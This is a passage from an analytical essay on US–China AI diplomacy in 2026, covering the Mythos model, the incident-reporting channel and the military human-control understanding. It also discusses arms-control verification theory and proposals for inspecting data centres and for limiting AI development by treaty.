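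Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without a sailor's approval. The broad version would forbid an AI system from controlling such a gun, while the narrow one would allow it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, warned that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may simply follow the machine's recommendation. He also said that China's armed forces want AI to decide faster than their enemies, which gives them a reason to prefer the narrow version.

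VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with it but doesn't mention military decisions, so the public evidence for the agreement is one American official's account. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

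It is also unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. The Korea Times had guessed in September that this meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange did take place, since they discussed AI there. But neither government seems to have published an account of a separate session at which officials compared risks or testing methods. On the day of the summit, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that details of the incident channel were still to be settled in the following days.

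### How does Beijing see the danger?

Most of what is publicly known about Chinese officials' private views comes from Americans who negotiated with them. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He thought Xi and Wang Yi sincerely believed that AI required some cooperation, but were in much less of a hurry than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time. In his view, China is less preoccupied than the United States with artificial general intelligence (AGI), so its officials found talk of losing control of AI abstract.

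Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese are as uninterested in AGI or as unaware of its risks as they claim. He thinks China remains behind because it lacks the computing power to catch up, not by choice. He said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

If Sullivan is right, new evidence could change Chinese officials' minds. In Remler's account, their indifference in Geneva was partly a negotiating position, which they might drop when they had something to gain. Singer offers a more mundane explanation, that diplomats without technical training could hardly have discussed runaway AI in depth even if they feared it. The three accounts are compatible, but the American witnesses have a reason to blame the Chinese delegation for the meeting's failure.

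Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told the newspaper that China sees "multiple races" and wants to use AI throughout its economy, including in manufacturing and robotics, rather than concentrate on AGI. Other specialists say that people in Washington find this hard to believe and suspect a hidden AGI programme. American officials could therefore take Chinese calm about losing control of AI for ignorance or deception, when China may simply have different plans for the technology.

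Chinese policy documents leave it unclear whether shared alarm brought about agreement. China had already said in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 that AI should always remain under human control, so Xi's use of the phrase in 2026 is weak evidence that Mythos or the summer's incidents had changed his mind. The initiative also criticised countries that obstruct others' AI development. At the Politburo session of April 2025, Xi warned of unprecedented risks but also called for AI chips and software that didn't depend on foreigners. In both cases, concern about the technology appeared alongside concern about the United States.

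The work of Chinese scientists is better evidence of change. Singer cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thought had produced results similar to his own company's. Singer concludes that Americans are no longer alone in taking such risks seriously. That is certainly true of some Chinese researchers, but it is harder to know whether it is true of Xi. Sullivan said in May 2026 that the Chinese leaders' sense of urgency had risen, though he had been out of government for more than a year by then.

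### How much have they agreed to?

| Meeting | What the two governments agreed | Level of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold talks on AI | Dialogue |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond the meeting itself | Dialogue |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Shared norm |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold talks on AI | Dialogue |
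| Washington, September 2026 | A new dialogue, and a channel for reporting incidents | Dialogue and a confidence-building measure |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By Bessent's account, humans should be involved in military decisions | Unwritten shared norm |

Under these agreements, both countries can train any model they like and build any weapon that keeps a human involved. The agreements provide for no inspectors and set no reporting requirements that a third party could check. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official quoted by VOA, said the September results might already be close to the most the current relationship can support.

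The first two of the five steps from warning to agreement partly succeeded in Washington in 2026, because the warning about hackers reached Trump and he acted on it. He also came to prefer cooperation, but only if it left American companies free to continue. Xi seems willing to cooperate at least that much. The two governments then completed the fifth step by choosing terms that required almost no checking.

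### Did Mythos bring them together?

Timing is the best evidence that alarm mattered. Washington showed little interest in AI talks with China for more than fourteen months after Trump returned to office. Anthropic then announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. On 6 May, according to Fudan University in Shanghai, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering an official dialogue led by Bessent, who had summoned the heads of the big banks to discuss Mythos. The Los Angeles Times, citing American officials, reported that alarm in both capitals had prompted the US-China discussions.

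The subject of the talks also changed as new dangers appeared. In May Bessent spoke about criminals and terrorists getting hold of powerful models, which was the main worry about Mythos. In September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the two governments agreed on a channel for incidents. In November Bessent spoke of keeping human judgement in command. The subject would have been less likely to change with events if AI had been on the agenda only to make a trade summit look more productive.

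But the idea of a channel came before the summer's incidents. American officials were proposing one in May, and Xi had supported something similar at Woodside. Reuters first reported plans for the dialogue on 21 July, the day OpenAI published its account of the break-in, so the planning must have started earlier. The incidents probably made the channel easier to agree on and gave officials a concrete example of what it was for.

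The evidence that Beijing was also alarmed is much weaker. Remler describes despair among Chinese technologists, but despair about catching up with a competitor reflects worry about that competitor. To Beijing, Mythos was primarily a threat from a rival, because it gave an American company a tool for breaking into computer networks that no Chinese company could match.

The two governments may therefore have been alarmed by the same model for different reasons. That would be enough for a hotline like the one of 1963, but it would be a poor basis for joint limits. China could remove the threat from a rival by building its own Mythos, which would make any shared danger worse.

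### Was it because America was ahead?

Bessent offered a different explanation in May. He told CNBC that Beijing was interested in discussing safeguards because the United States was ahead, and that he didn't think there would be discussions if China were leading. Lawder reported that Bessent also said Washington would put American "best practices" and "values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

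Chinese commentators said nearly the opposite. They argued in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries (Asia Times, 2026). In both versions, the other side entered talks out of weakness. Whether or not it was true, such a story would help officials who have to justify talks with a rival to their own public.

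The American lead can't explain the timing by itself, because the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks failed, and during Trump's first year back in office, when there were no talks. The lead may have made Washington more comfortable about talking, since officials who believe they are safely ahead would see less risk in discussing test methods with China.

But Bessent's plan to export American rules is also likely to make Chinese officials suspect a trap, much as Moscow suspected that the Baruch Plan would preserve the American monopoly on the bomb. Some Americans have the reverse worry. The Los Angeles Times reports that China presented itself as the weaker party in earlier negotiations, including those over its entry to the World Trade Organization, and won terms that Washington later regretted.

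### The trade truce

All of the 2026 steps came at meetings where trade was a main subject. Bessent handled both trade and AI, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that the September discussion of AI took place during trade consultations. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce, buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls while China's economy was struggling. If so, Beijing agreed to talk about AI as a way to keep Trump friendly while conceding little.

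This fits AI's low place in the official lists. It may also explain why Beijing agreed in September to a discussion that left out chips, which its diplomats had insisted on raising in Geneva. By then Beijing could pursue chips elsewhere. Lawder reported during the May summit that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, though Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals.

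The truce that Trump and Xi agreed on in Busan in October 2025 doesn't explain why AI came up when it did. Beijing's account of that meeting named AI as a promising area for cooperation, but no AI agreement followed. By their next meeting, Mythos existed, and they agreed to a dialogue on AI. This compares only two meetings, and other differences between them could also have mattered. But it suggests that Beijing was willing to talk about AI before Mythos, and that the new model mainly changed minds in Washington.

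Good relations were still probably necessary. Bessent could hardly have arranged an incident channel in a week if the two countries had been raising tariffs on each other that month. The channel may also depend on the truce, which runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Domestic politics

Most Americans thought AI was developing too quickly, and Trump's party faced congressional elections on 3 November. An agreement with China on AI safety might have helped to reassure voters, but he made little effort to use one that way. The May fact sheet focused on aircraft and beef. The September list did include AI, but the White House released it late on a Friday night. The military understanding came after the elections, in which the Republicans lost heavily. Ng quotes a consultant who thought Trump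 could gain politically from a farm deal, which was also easier to reach than one on AI or chips.

Domestic politics explains why the agreements are modest better than it explains why they exist. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because most of them believed the winner of the AI race would take everything. Trump's advisers were divided over regulating AI at home. A hotline was about as much as Bessent could propose without asking any of them to give something up.

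### Chip controls and "globalist regulation"

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent defended the restrictions and said the understanding would not affect the contest for AI supremacy. He added that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

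Officials may want both chip controls, to slow a rival down, and an incident channel, to learn quickly if one of the rival's models escapes. But slowing only China does nothing to stop an American model from escaping, so the controls make more sense as a response to fear of China or of misuse than to fear of losing control of AI.

Trump's public statements suggest the same. According to Cooperativa, he wrote on social media around the time of the September summit that AI should be left as it is. He told the APEC meeting in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said "we have to watch it". That speech is compatible with a channel for reporting incidents but not with a limit on what American companies may build.

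## What is needed besides alarm before leaders can agree?

In Shenzhen, Trump ruled out limits on American AI companies, so he and Xi have not had to work out how to verify compliance with any. If both leaders decided that racing was too dangerous, each would immediately want proof that the other had slowed down, but would worry about what else the other's inspectors might see.

### What else do inspectors see?

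Two rivals that agree to limit their weapons both save money, yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this incomplete, because a government can prove its compliance by giving inspectors unrestricted access. They wanted to explain why governments rarely do this.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A team that searches a military base for banned missiles also finds out how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to meet what they call the transparency and security requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating. The security requirement is that it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack or arm than keep the agreement.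 If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, there will be no deal, even though both sides would be better off with one.

In their model, one state could arm and the other monitors it. Arming costs *k* and succeeds in any period with probability λ. If it hasn't yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. Let *S* be what the two sides together gain from having a deal, and *T* what the arming state gains by succeeding rather than being caught. Leaving out the lower value of later payoffs, cheating does not pay if

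[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*T* − *k*.

The left side is the most a cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, *k* is 1, *S* is 10 and *T* is 60. The monitoring side then needs at least a 44 percent chance of detecting cheating. If its spies and satellites give it only a 20 percent chance, the other state has to admit inspectors. Suppose also that inspections that detect more than 70 percent of cheating would reveal too many military secrets. A deal is then possible at any detection rate between 44 and 70 percent. But if *T* rises to 100, the minimum rises to 89 percent, and no deal is possible.

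A warning that AI will give its owner a decisive advantage raises *T*, while a warning that a race could end in disaster for everyone raises *S*, because it makes the alternative to a deal worse. If *S* doubles to 20 while *T* stays at 100, a 39 percent chance of detection is enough. Coe and Vaynman's model does not include a shared disaster, and this extension of it assumes that the disaster would also spoil a successful cheat's victory. The extension suggests that fear of a shared danger can make up for some weakness in verification, while fear of a rival makes verification harder.

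Their most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was still hiding something.

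Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted wider inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its military stocks were. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to check a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators later found a narrower method, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

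Other factors also mattered in these cases, such as Gorbachev's wish to spend less on weapons. The ban on biological weapons fits the theory poorly, because governments signed it without a reliable way to detect a programme like Biopreparat. The trade-off explains why governments reject inspections better than it explains why they sometimes sign treaties without them.

### Inspecting a data centre

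The trade-off could be severe for AI. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable model, its customers' private data and work for the armed forces, all on the same kind of chip. Satellite images can show where a large data centre is, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways to check compliance, and find limits on the connections between chips especially promising. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to keep sending one another corrections to the model's internal numbers, while chips that are answering questions mostly need to send out text. A treaty could therefore hinder training, but still let models answer questions, by requiring data centres to divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with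 fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to everything outside.

This might work because chips have to send out far more data to train a model than to run it. As a rough estimate, a group of chips that writes 100,000 words a second sends out less than a megabyte a second. In training, one full set of corrections to a model with 100 billion internal numbers takes up about 200 gigabytes. Sending that set over a connection that carries one megabyte a second would take more than two days, and training a model takes many thousands of sets.

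Inspectors would enter the building, count the chips, check the wiring and leave cameras behind. Without reading any code, they could detect an attempt to join the groups of chips for a large training run. They would learn the number and location of the chips and the layout of the site, which would help a saboteur. But they would not see the models, much as the sensor at the missile factory did not reveal the design of permitted missiles.

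The limit would not reveal chips hidden elsewhere or stop anyone from using a dangerous model that already exists. Cheaters could also compress the corrections or send them less often. Scher and Thiergart consider progress in this kind of multi-site training one of the main difficulties for verification.

More thorough checks would usually expose more confidential information. Inspectors could repeat part of the work that a company says its chips have done and see whether the results match. This could catch a false declaration, but the company's code and data would have to go to a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

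In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose combining six largely independent methods of verification, so that a country that evaded one would still have to evade the others. The methods include security features inside chips, devices attached to chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but engineers have yet to build or test many of the devices. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, though they depend on employees' willingness to report their own government to a rival.

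Coe and Vaynman suggest another solution, a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes such a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Only countries that accepted its rules could import the most advanced chips. This restriction might work because one to three companies control many of the steps in making those chips, whereas each of the nuclear goods that governments restrict has between six and 59 manufacturers. But access to foreign chips will tempt China less as it gets better at making its own. China would also have reason to distrust the inspectors, because the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

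Even perfect inspections would not solve the problem that Fujimoto and Benz describe. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from any country can check, but nobody can yet measure in advance whether an AI model will cause harm. Governments could verify that companies were obeying a limit on computing power while those companies used better training methods to build increasingly dangerous models within the limit.

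### What terms would leaders accept?

A government may hesitate to sign a permanent limit, but a limit that anyone can abandon overnight offers little protection. Finke (2026) considers how an agreement might handle this in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He imagines that China and the NATO countries have capped the computing power used to train a model, and asks when they should raise the cap.

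A good condition for raising it would track the real danger, leave no doubt about whether governments had met it, preserve their freedom to decide, and resemble something that had worked in earlier treaties. No condition does well on all four. For instance, an agreement that expires after a set time is easy to check, but it may expire while AI is still dangerous.

Finke expects governments that believe strongly in the danger to care less about freedom of action and perfect proof. His example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which governments that feared nuclear war accepted international inspections that might otherwise have seemed too costly or intrusive. This agrees with the calculation above, in which a greater shared danger made weaker monitoring acceptable.

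Finke also thinks the gap between the leading countries matters. He estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, and expects that with a larger lead, governments would pay more attention to whether the conditions matched the danger and less to whether they were easy to check. This assumes that the leading country cares most about the danger. It might instead want a limit that preserved its lead, as Moscow suspected the United States did when it proposed the Baruch Plan. Finke doesn't test these assumptions about how governments would reason.

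He recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He chose four months because no one has built a frontier data centre in less time, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. But a member that planned to leave could start building before it gave notice.

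Finke's plan would leave the final decision to governments rather than a council of experts, but governments would have to agree on what the evidence showed. If a council decided, governments might disagree with it about whether mass unemployment matters as much as rogue AI, or might accept more or less risk than the experts would. They could also see its verdict as a loss of sovereignty and refuse to sign in the first place.

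### Whose warning would a rival believe?

Rivals will struggle to agree on the evidence if each relies on its own agencies. Xi could reasonably dismiss an American warning about loss of control as an attempt to slow China down, but he has better reason to believe one from a Chinese laboratory.

A joint assessment is harder to dismiss in this way, though it can't draw on secret evidence. The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit, where governments asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development appoint representatives to comment on drafts, but Bengio and the independent experts who write the report decide what it says. Governments can't weaken the text, as they can with the climate panel's summaries, but they don't have to accept it either. China backed the 2026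 edition, but Time magazine reported that the United States declined to, although it had backed the previous one.

The United Nations has a newer panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country, and publish a report each year. The panel does not cover military AI, so it leaves out much of what Washington and Beijing fear from each other. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The assessments that include the most countries currently have little support from the United States, whose companies lead the field.

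Scientists can also meet without their governments. In March 2024, Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that a system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published the following year also measured models against red lines, although the phrase is common enough that this may be a coincidence. Emanuel Adler's history of arms control suggests that such meetings can influence governments but take years to do so.

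Three Americans tried a similar approach in April 2026, a few weeks before Trump visited Beijing. They were Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes their six days in Shanghai and Beijing, where they spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry. Beall argued for restraint using both Western and Confucian ideas, Elmgren explained technical ways to monitor AI systems, and Kelly presented IST's warning signs for loss of control.

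Kelly and colleagues concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they don't report what anyone in China said to them, so readers can't tell whether their hosts agreed about the danger or were only being polite.

Scenario exercises avoid part of the problem, because participants don't have to agree on how likely a danger is. On 26 March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held one in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry spent a day discussing what AI might look like in 2030.

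Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain the design. The organisers combined five possible speeds of progress, high or low human control over AI, and many, two or one leading developers, which gives 30 possible futures. They selected five:

- progress stalls at roughly today's level
- AI is very capable, but still short of human level in some respects
- two or more developers have superintelligence they can control
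- one developer has superintelligence it can control
- nobody can control superintelligence

The main finding was that governments should prepare for all of these scenarios, and that rivals will probably have to cooperate to manage the worst dangers. In the second scenario, a country that uses too little AI falls behind, while one that uses too much becomes vulnerable to failures and may gradually hand its decisions over to machines. Even a government that knew how much AI to use might be unable to stick to that amount unless its rivals accepted similar limits. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also suggest that if the leading powers won't cooperate yet, other countries should lay the groundwork for agreements those powers could join later.

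The organisers chose extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them, and three of the five involve superintelligence. A group that spends a day on such futures is likely to conclude that the world needs international cooperation, so the finding is weaker evidence than it looks. Not all participants endorsed the final text, either. The method may be more useful, because American and Chinese officials who disagree about whether AI will escape human control could still work through what each would do if it did.

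### Sharing methods or setting limits

In July 2026, Brookings proposed keeping government talks modest. Technical specialists would meet regularly to share how they test models for a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, and how they reduce those dangers. Each side would adopt a precaution because it found it sensible, not in return for the other's restraint. Brookings thinks Biden and Xi did this when they affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. The talks would leave out chip export controls. They would also not press China to restrict its open-source models, since Beijing would see that pressure as a hidden attempt to hold China back.

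This plan avoids the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe because it gives inspectors nothing to check. The best argument against it is that governments that take only the precautions they would have taken anyway will keep racing for fear of falling behind. The first ozone convention set no limits, but Finke thinks AI is moving too fast for governments to start that way. He wants them to set limits first and work out later when to relax them.

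*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further. Its draft treaty would require countries to gather their AI chips at declared sites, where inspectors could monitor them or confirm that they were switched off. According to the paper, large data centres should be easy to verify because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. The paper presents this approach as the only feasible option short of destroying the existing stock, because current chips have poor security features.

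Supporters of a technical exchange can reasonably reply that a list of every AI site would also be a list of targets, that most of the tools for safer checks don't exist yet, and that a demand for binding limits could end the talks before anyone had built those tools. In July, Brookings thought even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too much to hope for in the next phase. Two months later Trump and Xi agreed to an incident channel, though without red lines, so Brookings may have been slightly too cautious.

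A technical exchange is much more likely than a treaty, but whether it would make a treaty easier depends on what the specialists work on. Brookings suggests testing and safeguards but doesn't mention verification. Years of technical talks prepared the way for the 1963 test ban. American and Chinese engineers could begin similar work by fitting slow connections in one small data centre in each country and inviting the other side to try to cheat. Neither government would have to slow its AI development to do this.
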